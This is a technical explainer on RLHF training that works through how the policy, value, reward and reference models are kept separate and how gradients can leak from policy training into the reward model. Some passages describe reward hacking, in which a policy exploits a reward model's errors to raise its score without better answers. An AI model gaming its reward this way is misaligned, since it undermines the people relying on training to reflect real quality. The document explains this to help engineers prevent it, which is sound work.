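# Keeping the policy, value model and reward model separate in RLHF training

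## The models in an RLHF pipeline and what trains each of them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same prompt, a second model learns from those comparisons to score any answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. OpenAI used this method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a family of models that follow instructions, and described the procedure in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The last stage of that procedure uses four networks. Two of them start as exact copies of the other two, so it is easy to lose track of which network a given piece of training should change and which it should leave alone.

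The *policy* is the language model being trained. The *reward model* takes a prompt and a finished answer and outputs a single number, the score. The *value model*, or critic, takes a partly written answer and predicts the reward it will receive once finished. The *reference model* is a fixed copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, and training uses it to measure how far the policy has drifted. All four consist of a language model's body (the backbone) with a small output layer (the head) on top. In the policy and the reference model, the head gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). OpenAI replaced that head in the reward and value models with one that outputs a single number.

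| Model | Starting checkpoint (saved weights) in InstructGPT | Loss that trains it | Changes during reinforcement learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | GPT-3 after supervised training on human-written answers | PPO policy loss, computed from the penalised reward | Yes |
| Value model | The trained reward model | Squared error against the reward that followed | Yes |
| Reward model | A 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 fine-tuned on public language datasets | Pairwise comparison loss, before reinforcement learning starts | No |
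| Reference model | The same checkpoint as the policy | None | No |

The main text of OpenAI's paper describes the reward model as starting from the supervised model, but the appendix gives the starting point shown in the table. The appendix attributes this choice mostly to historical reasons and reports similar results from other starting points, so the choice matters little. The value model's starting point matters more. In *Lecture 4* of a course on RLHF, Lambert explains that a value model copied from the reward model predicts values close to the actual rewards from the outset, whereas one with a random head needs fewer resources but makes early training unstable.

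The networks need not be the same size. OpenAI used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model, and a value model of equal size, with policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. It avoided a 175-billion-parameter reward model because training was less stable at that size and needed much more compute. The usual argument against keeping all the networks separate is that they take up too much memory. Lambert estimates that four 7-billion-parameter models need about 56 gigabytes for the weights alone, and some implementations save memory by sharing a backbone.

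### How the reward model learns

The reward model does its learning before the policy's reinforcement learning begins. OpenAI's labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and every ranking yields a set of pairs with a preferred and a rejected answer. The loss is

$$L_{\text{RM}}(\psi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\psi(x,y_w) - r_\psi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

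Here $\psi$ is the reward model's weights, $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the labeller preferred and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. $D$ is the set of comparisons, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it, $r_\psi(x,y)$ is the score, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. OpenAI also averages over the pairs that come from one prompt. If the preferred answer scores one point higher, the model in effect assigns a 73% probability that a labeller would choose it, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69.

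This loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding ten to every score would not change it. A score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other scores produced by the same weights. Because the loss does not fix a zero point, OpenAI shifted the trained reward model's output so that human-written answers averaged zero.

### One answer through one training step

In this example, the policy responds to the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" with "It is Canberra", and each word counts as one token. The numbers below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

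The reward model reads the question and the whole answer and returns 1.0. The reference model then reads the same text and gives the probability it would have assigned to each token. Training subtracts a penalty for the gap between the two models:

$$R(x,y) = r_\psi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy's weights, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The average of $\log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$ over the policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so training code applies the penalty to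 each token separately and adds the reward model's score at the last token. For example, if the log-probability gaps for three tokens are 0.2, 0 and 0.4, $\beta$ is 0.05 and the reward model's score is 1, the tokens receive rewards of −0.01, 0 and 0.98.

OpenAI added the penalty to limit over-optimisation, also known as reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. A reward model only approximates human judgement, so a policy that moves far enough from its starting point may produce answers that the reward model scores highly but people do not like. How strong the penalty must be depends on the reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a comparison of preference-training methods, used a $\beta$ of 0.05 but lowered it to 0.0325 for larger reward models, which fits earlier evidence that better reward models are harder to over-optimise.

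Next comes the value model. Suppose it predicted a final reward of 0.5 from the prompt alone, 0.6 after "It" and 0.7 after "It is". The advantage says how much better things went than predicted:

$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward at token $t$, $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens written before $t$, and $V_\phi(s_t)$ is the prediction of the value model with weights $\phi$. This prediction is set to zero once the answer is finished. The discount $\gamma$ shrinks later rewards (OpenAI applied none, so $\gamma=1$), and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on actual rewards rather than the value model's next prediction. With both at 1, the sum reduces to the remaining reward minus the prediction, which gives advantages of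 0.47, 0.38 and 0.28. The reward was higher than predicted at all three tokens, so the update should make all three more likely.

PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the algorithm OpenAI used, comes from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. Its policy loss is

$$L_{\text{policy}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\right]$$

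where the ratio $\rho_t$ is the probability the policy now gives to token $t$ divided by the probability it gave that token when it wrote the answer, $\mathbb{E}_t$ is an average over tokens, and $\epsilon$ a small number, 0.2 in InstructGPT. The clip function holds the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. Once "It" has become 20% more likely than it was, making it likelier still no longer lowers the loss, and that token stops pushing on the weights. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 without it.

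The value model has a loss of its own, the squared error between its prediction and a target:

$$L_{\text{value}}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\big(V_\phi(s_t) - V_t^{\text{target}}\big)^2\right]$$

The target $V_t^{\text{target}}$ is the old prediction plus the advantage, and training treats it as a constant. In this example the targets are 0.97, 0.98 and 0.98. Many programs add the two losses with a weighting factor. This is only a convenience when the policy and critic are separate networks, since neither loss depends on the other network's weights. If they share a backbone, both losses update the same weights. PPO allows this design, and OpenAI compared it with separate networks in its 2020 work on summarisation.

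The reward model scores each answer before the program computes the policy loss or the value loss. Lambert lists what a program stores when the policy writes an answer: the tokens, the policy's probabilities and the value model's predictions at that point, the reference model's probabilities, and the rewards. Each later update recomputes only the current policy's probabilities and the current value model's predictions.

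### Why the policy needs the reward only as a number

A gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. An optimiser moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Programs compute gradients by automatic differentiation. *Autograd mechanics*, part of the documentation for the widely used training library PyTorch, outlines the process. PyTorch records each operation in a graph as it computes the loss, then works backwards through the graph from the loss to the weights, applying the chain rule. Weights are trainable by default, so any weight used to compute the loss will receive a gradient, even if the programmer did not intend it.

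Sampling interrupts that graph. The policy's probabilities vary smoothly with its weights, but the chosen token is a whole number from a list, and "Canberra" has no derivative. The policy can still learn, thanks to a result known as the score-function identity. Write the expected reward as a sum over all possible answers, each weighted by its probability. Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, and $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ by the chain rule, so

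$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] = \sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\, r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The reward appears on the right only as a multiplier. Nobody has to differentiate it, so it could come from a neural network, a lookup table or a person typing in a score. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) shows more generally that the estimator needs sampled values of the function but not its derivatives, and that it works for discrete variables and discontinuous functions. The estimates are noisier as a result, and the value model is used to reduce the noise. Subtracting a prediction that does not depend on the chosen token leaves the average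 gradient unchanged, as Lambert shows in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

So a program can detach the reward, that is, treat it as a constant with no path back to whatever computed it, and lose nothing. The derivation does assume that $r$ itself is independent of $\theta$. If the policy and the reward model share weights, a second term appears:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r_\theta(x,y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y)\right]$$

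The added term raises the scores of answers already written by changing the scorer. Detaching the reward removes exactly this term, so the result is no longer the full gradient of the expected score. This is desirable because the full gradient would also train the system to score its own answers more generously.

The KL penalty contains $\theta$, but training code still detaches it. This is harmless because the gradient term that detaching drops is the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over the policy's own answers, which is zero because probabilities always sum to one. Backpropagating through the sampled log-ratio instead of adding it to the reward would keep only that term, leaving the policy with no penalty in expectation. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) separates this term from the rest of the gradient for KL estimates in general, and *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient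 estimation for RL* (2025) reports that a number of open-source projects and papers differentiate through such estimates, which does not in general give the right gradient.

### Three routes of influence

Policy training can affect a reward model, or draw on it, in three ways that people often run together.

The policy's loss can change the reward model's weights, which is called a gradient leak. This requires an unbroken path in the computation graph from the loss to weights that an optimiser can update. After a leak, the same answer gets a different score even though no person has expressed a new preference. The value model's loss can cause the same problem. The value model should start as a copy of the reward model, but if a program assigns the same object to both names instead of copying it, training the value model also trains the reward model.

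Gradients can also flow through a reward model with fixed weights into the policy. These gradients indicate which small changes to the output would raise the score, so they provide far more detailed information than the score alone. In ordinary text generation, the sampling step blocks them. In an image generator, they can reach the weights because the pixels vary smoothly with the weights, and some developers deliberately train image generators this way.

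The policy can also affect what the next reward model learns through the comparison data, although no gradient passes between them. OpenAI describes a repeated procedure in which labellers compare answers from the current best policy, those comparisons are used to train a new reward model, and that reward model is used to train a new policy. In practice, most of the comparisons for InstructGPT came from supervised models and some came from PPO policies.

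### Freezing weights and detaching an output

Freezing a model fixes only its weights. In PyTorch, a programmer marks the weights as not requiring gradients, so the backward pass computes none for them and the optimiser leaves them unchanged. But PyTorch still records an operation if any of its inputs requires a gradient, so gradients will pass through a frozen reward model if its input depends differentiably on the policy.

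PyTorch's *torch.Tensor.detach* returns the same value cut off from the computation graph. Running the reward model in no-grad mode has the same effect on the score and saves memory, because PyTorch never records the calculation. Both methods block gradients only through the score, so another loss can still update the reward model's weights. If the same network serves as both critic and reward model, the critic's loss still trains it. Detaching the score also doesn't protect a backbone shared with the policy, because gradients still reach it through the factor $\log \pi_\theta$ in the policy's loss.

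| Operation | Policy's or critic's loss changes the reward model's weights | Gradients pass through the reward model into the policy | Answers become data for a new reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the reward model's weights | Prevented | Still possible | Still possible |
| Detach the score | Prevented only if no other loss reaches those weights | Prevented | Still possible |
| Do both | Prevented | Prevented | Still possible |

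PyTorch's documentation warns that the `eval()` setting does not switch off gradients. The setting changes how certain layers behave, such as those that randomly drop units during training. Gradients can therefore still reach a reward model in evaluation mode.

Even together, these precautions do not prevent over-optimisation. A policy can learn to exploit the errors of a frozen, detached reward model from its scores alone.

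Some pipelines have fewer networks to keep separate. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) has no value model. Instead, the policy writes several answers to one prompt, and the advantage of each is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. For tasks with checkable answers, as in much of mathematics, a verifier can replace the reward model. If the verifier is a fixed program that compares the final answer with a known solution, it has no weights that training could change by mistake, though the policy may still find wrong answers that the program accepts.

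## What happens when policy training changes the reward model: a worked example

Suppose a programmer forgets both precautions, so the score stays attached to the computation graph and the optimiser that trains the policy also holds the reward model's weights. Two ways of writing the policy loss can then train the policy identically but push the scores in opposite directions. An example with one prompt and two possible answers is small enough to work out by hand.

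Suppose the policy writes a good answer $a$ with probability 0.2 and a bad answer $b$ with probability 0.8. The reward model initially gives them scores $r_a = 1$ and $r_b = 0$, so the average score is 0.2. The gap between the scores, which trains the policy to prefer $a$, is 1. To isolate the effect of policy training on the reward model, we hold the policy fixed and train the two scores directly. Let $s$ be the learning rate times the number of steps. Under plain gradient descent, a score with a constant slope changes by that slope times $s$.

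In a real network, a score depends on many weights, and how much it changes also depends on how sensitive it is to them. The values of $s$ below therefore show the order in which the effects appear, but they can't be converted into a number of training steps.

### Maximising the expected score

With only two answers, a program can compute the expected score exactly and maximise it:

$$J = 0.2\,r_a + 0.8\,r_b, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial r_a} = 0.2, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial r_b} = 0.8$$

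Each score rises in proportion to its answer's probability, so $r_a = 1 + 0.2s$ and $r_b = 0.8s$. The gap is $1 - 0.6s$, which reaches zero at $s = 1/0.6$, or about 1.7. Both answers then score about 1.33. The average score has also climbed from 0.2 to 1.33, even though the policy has not changed. Under the original scores, the highest possible average was 1, which the policy would have reached by writing $a$ every time. For larger $s$, the bad answer has the higher score, and a policy trained on these scores would learn to write it.

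The reversal happens only because the bad answer is more common. If $a$ had started with probability 0.8, its score would have moved further ahead of $b$'s. In a live run, the policy would also be learning to write $a$ while $b$'s score caught up, and the outcome would depend on which happened faster.

*Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an even smaller example, for agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. The agent has one available action, with a true reward of 1/2, and the model predicts a reward of $1/2 + \theta$, where $\theta$ is a parameter that the policy and the model share. The predicted return has a derivative of one with respect to $\theta$, so training can raise it. This derivative "changes the model, not the policy", since an agent with a single action has nothing to improve.

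*POPCORN* (2020), a method for learning a policy from recorded data, deliberately blocks this path. The concern was that the optimiser would otherwise just make every reward large, producing a policy that looks excellent under the model but performs terribly in the real environment. *POPCORN* therefore fits the reward function in a separate step, to the rewards actually observed. The two-answer example has no such outside data to constrain its scores. Letting the gradient pass through the reward is not always a mistake, though. *REAL* (2026) trains language models to grade text, using a reward that depends on the policy's own weights, and keeps the extra gradient term because it refines the predicted grade.

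A real reward model can also inflate its scores without reordering them. If its output layer adds a constant to every score, the slope for that constant is $0.2 + 0.8 = 1$, larger than the slope for either answer alone. Part of the leak would then raise every score equally, and the average score could climb for some time before any preference reversed.

### Why a log-probability loss lowers the scores

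Training code for text samples an answer $y$ and usually minimises a loss built from its probability. The simplest is $L = -r(y)\log\pi(y)$, the form that follows from the score-function identity. If the score is attached, its slope is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(y)} = -\log \pi(y)$$

The logarithm of a probability below one is negative, so this slope is positive, and gradient descent lowers the score. Each time $a$ comes up, its score falls by the learning rate times 1.61, and each time $b$ comes up, by the learning rate times 0.22. Weighting these by how often the policy writes each answer gives the expected rates:

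$$-0.2\log 0.2 \approx 0.32 \ \text{ for } a, \qquad -0.8\log 0.8 \approx 0.18 \ \text{ for } b$$

The gap is now about $1 - 0.143s$, and the ranking reverses at $s \approx 7$, when both scores are near −1.24. The good answer's score falls faster because the answer is rare. A rare answer appears less often, but its score drops much further each time it does, and with two answers the larger drop always outweighs the lower frequency.

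So maximising the expected score raises both numbers, and minimising a loss that gives the policy the same expected gradient lowers them. The explanation is that the second loss is a surrogate, an expression chosen so that its derivative with respect to the policy's weights comes out right. Its derivative with respect to anything else has no intended meaning. In their 2015 work on computation graphs, Schulman and colleagues give two interchangeable surrogates. One multiplies the sampled cost by $\log\pi$, the other by the ratio of $\pi$ to its value at the time of sampling. At the moment of sampling, both have the same gradient for the policy, by the same chain rule that gave the score-function identity. Their values differ, however. The logarithm is negative and the ratio is exactly 1. The policy's gradient depends on the slope of the multiplier, while the leak depends on its value:

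$$L = -w(\theta)\,r \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r} = -w(\theta)$$

A negative multiplier lowers the score and a positive one raises it. Replacing $\log\pi$ with $\log\pi + 10$ would leave the policy's expected gradient unchanged but raise both scores. With the ratio as the multiplier, every sampled answer's score rises at rate 1. Because the policy samples $a$ 20% of the time and $b$ 80% of the time, the expected rates are 0.2 for $a$ and 0.8 for $b$, the same as in the first calculation. A PPO loss that uses the reward minus the critic's prediction therefore inflates scores on its first update.

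Both surrogates assume a constant cost. *DiCE* (2018), a paper on estimating higher derivatives in the same kind of graph, points out that treating the sampled costs as fixed keeps a term of the form $\log(p)\,\nabla Q$ out of the gradient, where $Q$ is the cost. When $Q$ is a reward instead, that term is the leak in the log-probability case.

### Comparing answers within a group

GRPO multiplies the ratio by an advantage measured against the group's average. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation for now, the loss for $G$ answers to one prompt is

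$$L = -\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\rho_i\,(r_i - \bar r) = -\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(\rho_i - \bar\rho)\,r_i, \qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i} = \frac{\rho_i - \bar\rho}{G}$$

where $\rho_i$ is answer $i$'s probability ratio and the bars mark group averages. The two sums are equal because subtracting the average from one factor has the same effect as subtracting it from the other. Each score therefore moves in proportion to its own ratio minus the group's average ratio.

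On the first update after sampling, every ratio is 1 and nothing leaks. In Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the GRPO loss divides the policy's probability by a no-gradient copy of itself, so the ratio equals 1 at every token. A program that makes one update per batch with this loss would never leak through it, even with the score attached. But many programs reuse a batch. Lambert gives two to six passes as typical for PPO, and *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how repeated updates on one group move the policy steadily away from the version that generated the answers.

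Suppose a group has one copy of $a$ and four of $b$, and the first update raised $a$'s probability from 0.2 to 0.22. The ratios are now 1.1 for $a$ and 0.975 for $b$, and they average 1 across the group. Over the next updates, $a$'s score rises at a rate of $0.1/5 = 0.02$, and $b$'s score falls at the same rate, counting all four copies. The gap between the scores widens, and here the leak happens to agree with the human preference. If an update on some other prompt had instead lowered $a$'s probability to 0.18, the ratios would be 0.9 and 1.025, so the score of $a$, the good answer, would fall at a rate of 0.02 and the score of $b$, the bad one, would rise at the same rate. The leak raises the score of whichever answer has already become more likely, regardless of why it did.

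*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) derives a term of the same form for a model trained to find the faulty step in a solution, using only labels for whether the whole solution failed. The model combines its step-by-step error predictions into a weighted average, with larger weights on larger predictions. If gradients also pass through the weights, each prediction receives an extra push proportional to its distance from that average. An early, possibly wrong guess about the error's location can then reinforce itself, so the paper detaches the weights.

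GRPO's division by the standard deviation keeps the first-update leak at zero. In the two-answer example, it also removes the later leak, apart from the effect of the tiny constant added to avoid dividing by zero. With only two distinct scores, the standardised advantages depend on which score is higher and how many copies there are of each, but not on the size of the gap. With three or more distinct scores, the leak can return. PPO's clipping does not stop the leak. Once an answer with a positive advantage passes the upper limit, the policy gets no further gradient from it, but the loss still contains the advantage multiplied by 1.2, so the score keeps changing.

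Centring the rewards does not help on the first update if the loss uses log-probabilities, because those already differ between $a$ and $b$. Lambert's short example of REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, subtracts the batch's average reward and multiplies the result by $\log\pi$. With an attached score and the same batch of one $a$ and four $b$'s, $a$'s score would fall and $b$'s would rise, each at a rate of 0.22, and the ranking would reverse at $s \approx 2.3$.

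### Leaks through the value model

Gradients can also reach the reward model through the critic's loss. Lambert's code uses half the squared error, $\tfrac12(V - r)^2$ in the simplest case, where $V$ is the critic's prediction and $r$ is the reward that followed. Gradient descent moves $V$ towards $r$, as it should. If $r$ is still attached to the computation graph, it also moves $r$ towards $V$, because moving either one closer to the other lowers the loss.

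A perfect critic given only the prompt predicts 0.2, the average score. If we hold that prediction fixed, $a$'s score initially falls at a rate of $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$, and $b$'s rises at $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. The ranking never reverses, but the gap has halved by $s \approx 2.6$ and continues to shrink towards zero, so the reward model gradually loses the distinction it was trained to make.

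Critics usually learn from targets that include some of their own earlier predictions. The usual reason for holding these targets fixed, as *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, is to stop the regression from chasing its own output. When a target includes a reward model's score, holding it fixed also stops training from moving that score towards the critic's prediction.

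The policy's loss should not update the critic either. The advantage is the reward minus the critic's prediction, $V$. If $V$ is not detached in a ratio loss, training can lower the loss by lowering $V$, which makes every answer appear to have gone better than predicted. *Efficient Paths and Dense Rewards* (2026) guards against a similar shortcut. It rewards each reasoning step for making the correct answer more probable than it was after the previous step, and treats the earlier probability as a constant so that the model cannot increase its reward by lowering its own baseline. Lambert detaches the advantages and the critic's targets in two separate lines, and omitting either one could leave a path for gradients. verl, a widely used training library, computes both inside a no-gradient block.

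None of this helps if the value model and the reward model are the same object in memory. Take a one-step example in which the shared network produces a single number $r$, which the program reads once as the score and once as the prediction. The program subtracts a KL penalty $k$ from the score and detaches the result, so the target is the constant $T = r - k$. With learning rate $\eta$,

$$L = \tfrac12 (V - T)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial V} = V - T = r - (r - k) = k, \qquad r \leftarrow r - \eta k$$

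The critic's loss lowers the score even though the detached target works as intended. On the next step, the program scores the answer again and subtracts the penalty from the new, lower score. This lowers the target too, so the prediction never reaches it. The Canberra answer had a total penalty of 0.03, so at a learning rate of 0.1 its score would fall by 0.003 per step, or 3 points over a thousand steps if the penalty stayed the same.

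The penalty differs between answers, which makes the fault worse than a uniform decline. Suppose training has raised $a$'s probability from 0.2 to 0.3 and lowered $b$'s from 0.8 to 0.7, with a penalty strength $\beta$ of 0.05. The penalty is then 0.020 for $a$ and −0.007 for $b$, because $b$ has become less likely than it was under the reference model. So $a$'s score falls and $b$'s rises, and if the policy stayed there, the ranking would reverse at $s \approx 93$. Answers lose score for becoming more likely, and successful training makes good answers more likely. A real critic also makes predictions for unfinished answers, and those would move the shared weights in ways this arithmetic does not capture.

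### What an engineer would see

The table shows the average score, which starts at 0.2, and the gap between $a$ and $b$, which starts at 1. Training programs normally log the average score but not the gap. The policy never changes, so any change in either number comes from the leak.

| Loss with the score left attached | Average at $s=2$ | Gap at $s=2$ | Average at $s=7$ | Gap at $s=7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
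| Expected score, or ratio with uncentred reward (first update) | 1.56 | −0.20 | 4.96 | −3.20 |
| Log-probability | −0.21 | 0.71 | −1.25 | about 0 |
| Log-probability, centred on the batch average | 0.47 | 0.11 | 1.13 | −2.11 |
| Ratio, centred on the group average (first update) | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Critic's squared error, prediction fixed at 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

The first row is the most misleading case because its reward curve looks like success. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation says the logged RLHF reward "should keep going up" if training works, and Lambert lists a steady upward trend as healthy. A run with this leak would pass both checks. An engineer who noticed that the answers were no better would probably suspect ordinary over-optimisation, which produces the same curve. Under over-optimisation, however, an old answer keeps its old score, whereas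 with the leak that score can change. The KL divergence may also offer a hint, since a reward that climbs while the policy has barely moved from the reference model needs another explanation.

A judge model outside the training run gives a more reliable check than the reward score. Hugging Face reports that GPT-4o mini preferred its PPO-trained summariser's outputs 64.7% of the time, against 33.0% for the model before reinforcement learning. A leak that inflated reward scores could not have raised that figure directly, because GPT-4o mini's judgments don't depend on the reward model.

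Falling scores at least prompt someone to investigate, though they would probably suspect the learning rate or the KL penalty before noticing that the reward and value models are shared. In the example with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, the average score rises because $b$ gains score and is more common than $a$, which loses score. The average has risen only from 0.30 to 0.43 by the time the ranking reverses, and such a slow rise looks like ordinary progress.

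The critic's leak may cause no early symptoms. In the last row, the average ends close to where it began, while the gap shrinks to a fifth of its size. The critic's loss would also fall, which Lambert's debugging checklist lists as a good sign. Many PPO programs also rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard spread, which would restore the shrinking differences to full size before the policy is updated.

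With the centred ratio loss, the gradient is zero on the first update, so a check made then may miss the open path to the reward model. The gradients that reach the reward model later are small, but they can still do harm. AdamW, PPO Trainer's default optimiser, scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a small but consistent gradient can move a weight almost as far as a large one. The logged loss doesn't reveal the problem either. In a forum thread titled *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a user's loss stayed near zero while the gradient norm ranged from about 0.06 to 0.12. A reply explained that the advantages sum to zero, so the reported loss contains only the KL term. That run was healthy, but its loss curve would have looked much the same if the score had been left attached to the computation graph.

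### Reported accidents

A brief search found no published case of policy training changing an RLHF reward model by accident, so the account above is derived rather than based on reported incidents. Such bugs may be rare, because standard code computes scores without gradients, or engineers may fix them without writing them up.

A user's script in the GitHub issue *PPOTrainer training raises 'tuple' object has no attribute 'logits' error* contains a related mistake. It passes the policy itself as the value model. The script shows how easily one object can end up under two names, although the reward model is a separate argument and the run crashed while reading the reference model's output.

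The closest documented accident involves RLlib, a general reinforcement learning library. It has a setting that is supposed to give the policy and the value function separate layers. In *What is the intended architecture of PPO vf_share_layers=False when using an LSTM*, the user mannyv reported that the two still shared layers whenever the model included an LSTM, a type of network with memory. The user found the problem by reading the library's code, not by noticing an odd training curve, and posted network diagrams showing the shared layers. A developer confirmed the bug, said that a proper fix would take many changes, and suggested writing a custom model in the meantime.

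## One network as policy and reward model: OpenAI's 2019 attempt and later single-model systems

Some developers have put the policy and the reward model in one network. OpenAI tried this three years before InstructGPT but could not get it to work, so the results in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) come from separate networks. OpenAI used human feedback to train a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on four tasks: continuing a story cheerfully, continuing it with vivid description, summarising Reddit posts and summarising news articles. Labellers chose the best of four answers, and a reward model learned to predict their choices.

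### Why the shared network appealed, and how it failed

The shared design was a single backbone with one head for choosing tokens and another for scoring answers. Ziegler and colleagues thought the policy's reinforcement learning might serve as extra training for the reward model. A reward model that improved along with the policy might stay too strong for the policy to exploit. Sharing would also save computation, because both heads could use the same pass through the backbone.

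In 2019, OpenAI tried several times to train one network as both policy and reward model, but the attempts failed. OpenAI attributed this to an imbalance in the data. There were at most 60,000 labelled samples for the reward model but 2 million episodes for the policy, each consisting of one prompt and one answer. Keeping the network good at both jobs took many passes through the labelled samples, which made the reward model overfit to them and judge new samples less well.

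Ziegler and colleagues trained their separate reward models for only one pass over the comparisons, to avoid overfitting. In their published settings for summarisation, the policy received about 15,600 updates, while the reward model went through its comparisons in about 1,900 batches of 32. If a shared network had trained on 32 comparisons alongside every policy update, it would have seen each comparison about eight times. For the style tasks, with 5,000 comparisons in batches of eight, it would have seen each one more than twelve times.

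A shared network probably needs repeated reward updates because the policy's loss keeps changing the backbone that the reward head uses, even if the program stops gradients from flowing through the reward score. With too few reward updates, the head receives features it wasn't trained on.

The evidence for this is thin. The paper covers the failure in two paragraphs and gives no measured comparison between shared and separate networks. Poor weighting of the two losses, for example, might have caused some of the trouble. The authors hoped that later work would overcome the problem.

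### Why each new reward model started from the original language model

Even with separate networks, a reward model trained on the original model's writing may misjudge a policy that has since learned to write differently. For summarisation, Ziegler and colleagues therefore kept collecting comparisons of the current policy's answers during training. They trained the reward model once before the policy's first episode and 19 more times as the policy trained. Labellers had to supply three quarters of the additional labels by the halfway point, and policy training paused if they fell behind.

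Each retraining discarded the previous reward model and started a new one from the original language model's backbone and a random output layer. The new model was trained for a single pass through all the labels collected so far. The paper's only explanation for not starting from the current policy's backbone is a reference to the failed shared network. The policy's backbone might seem a more natural choice, since it had already been trained on the task.

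The connection is probably that a backbone copied from the policy keeps every change from policy training, including any that helped it exploit the previous reward model. One pass through a small set of labels might not undo those changes. Starting afresh also followed the single-pass rule, because a reward model that kept its weights between retrainings would have seen the earliest labels 20 times by the end.

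The researchers also rescaled every new reward model so that its scores for the original model's answers had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, because comparisons alone do not determine a zero point. In this design, the policy influences the next reward model only through the answers that people compare.

### Why the authors came to recommend batches

Collecting labels during training seemed to help with summarisation. In the paper's results table, labellers preferred the resulting summaries to those from a policy trained with a fixed set of labels 64% of the time for Reddit posts and 65% for news, though the introduction gives 71% for Reddit. On the style tasks, the two methods performed about equally well.

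But the system was hard to run. Data collection, reward-model training and policy training depended on one another, so a bug in one could ruin the whole run, and the researchers often had to switch to a fixed dataset to find the fault. Quality control was also harder, because a careless labeller's answers could enter the reward model's training data before anyone noticed.

The summarisation policies copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news, yet labellers preferred their summaries to human-written ones 96% and 84% of the time. OpenAI's researchers suspect that some labellers mainly checked for copying, which is quick to do, and say that the online setup made the problem harder to catch. Keeping the networks separate does not protect against this problem, since the reward model may have learned exactly what the labellers rewarded.

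Ziegler and colleagues therefore recommended working in batches, the cycle later used for InstructGPT. Developers would freeze the reward model while training the policy, and collect new comparisons only after that training finished. Labellers can take longer over each batch, and engineers can debug one component at a time. Developers can still retrain the reward model from scratch each time, using all the labels collected so far.

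### Models that judge in words

Most later attempts to share one network drop the separate reward head. The language model judges an answer by writing text, using the same output layer it uses to write answers, with a different prompt for each task. It can then use what it learned in pretraining to judge answers, whereas OpenAI's reward head started from random weights.

Yuan and colleagues' *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) is an early example of a single-model system. According to *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the model writes several answers to a prompt, scores them itself, and then trains to prefer the ones it scored highest. The updated model then repeats the cycle. Training can stall if the model's judgement improves more slowly than its writing, so a 2024 follow-up by Wu and colleagues also has the model judge its own judgements.

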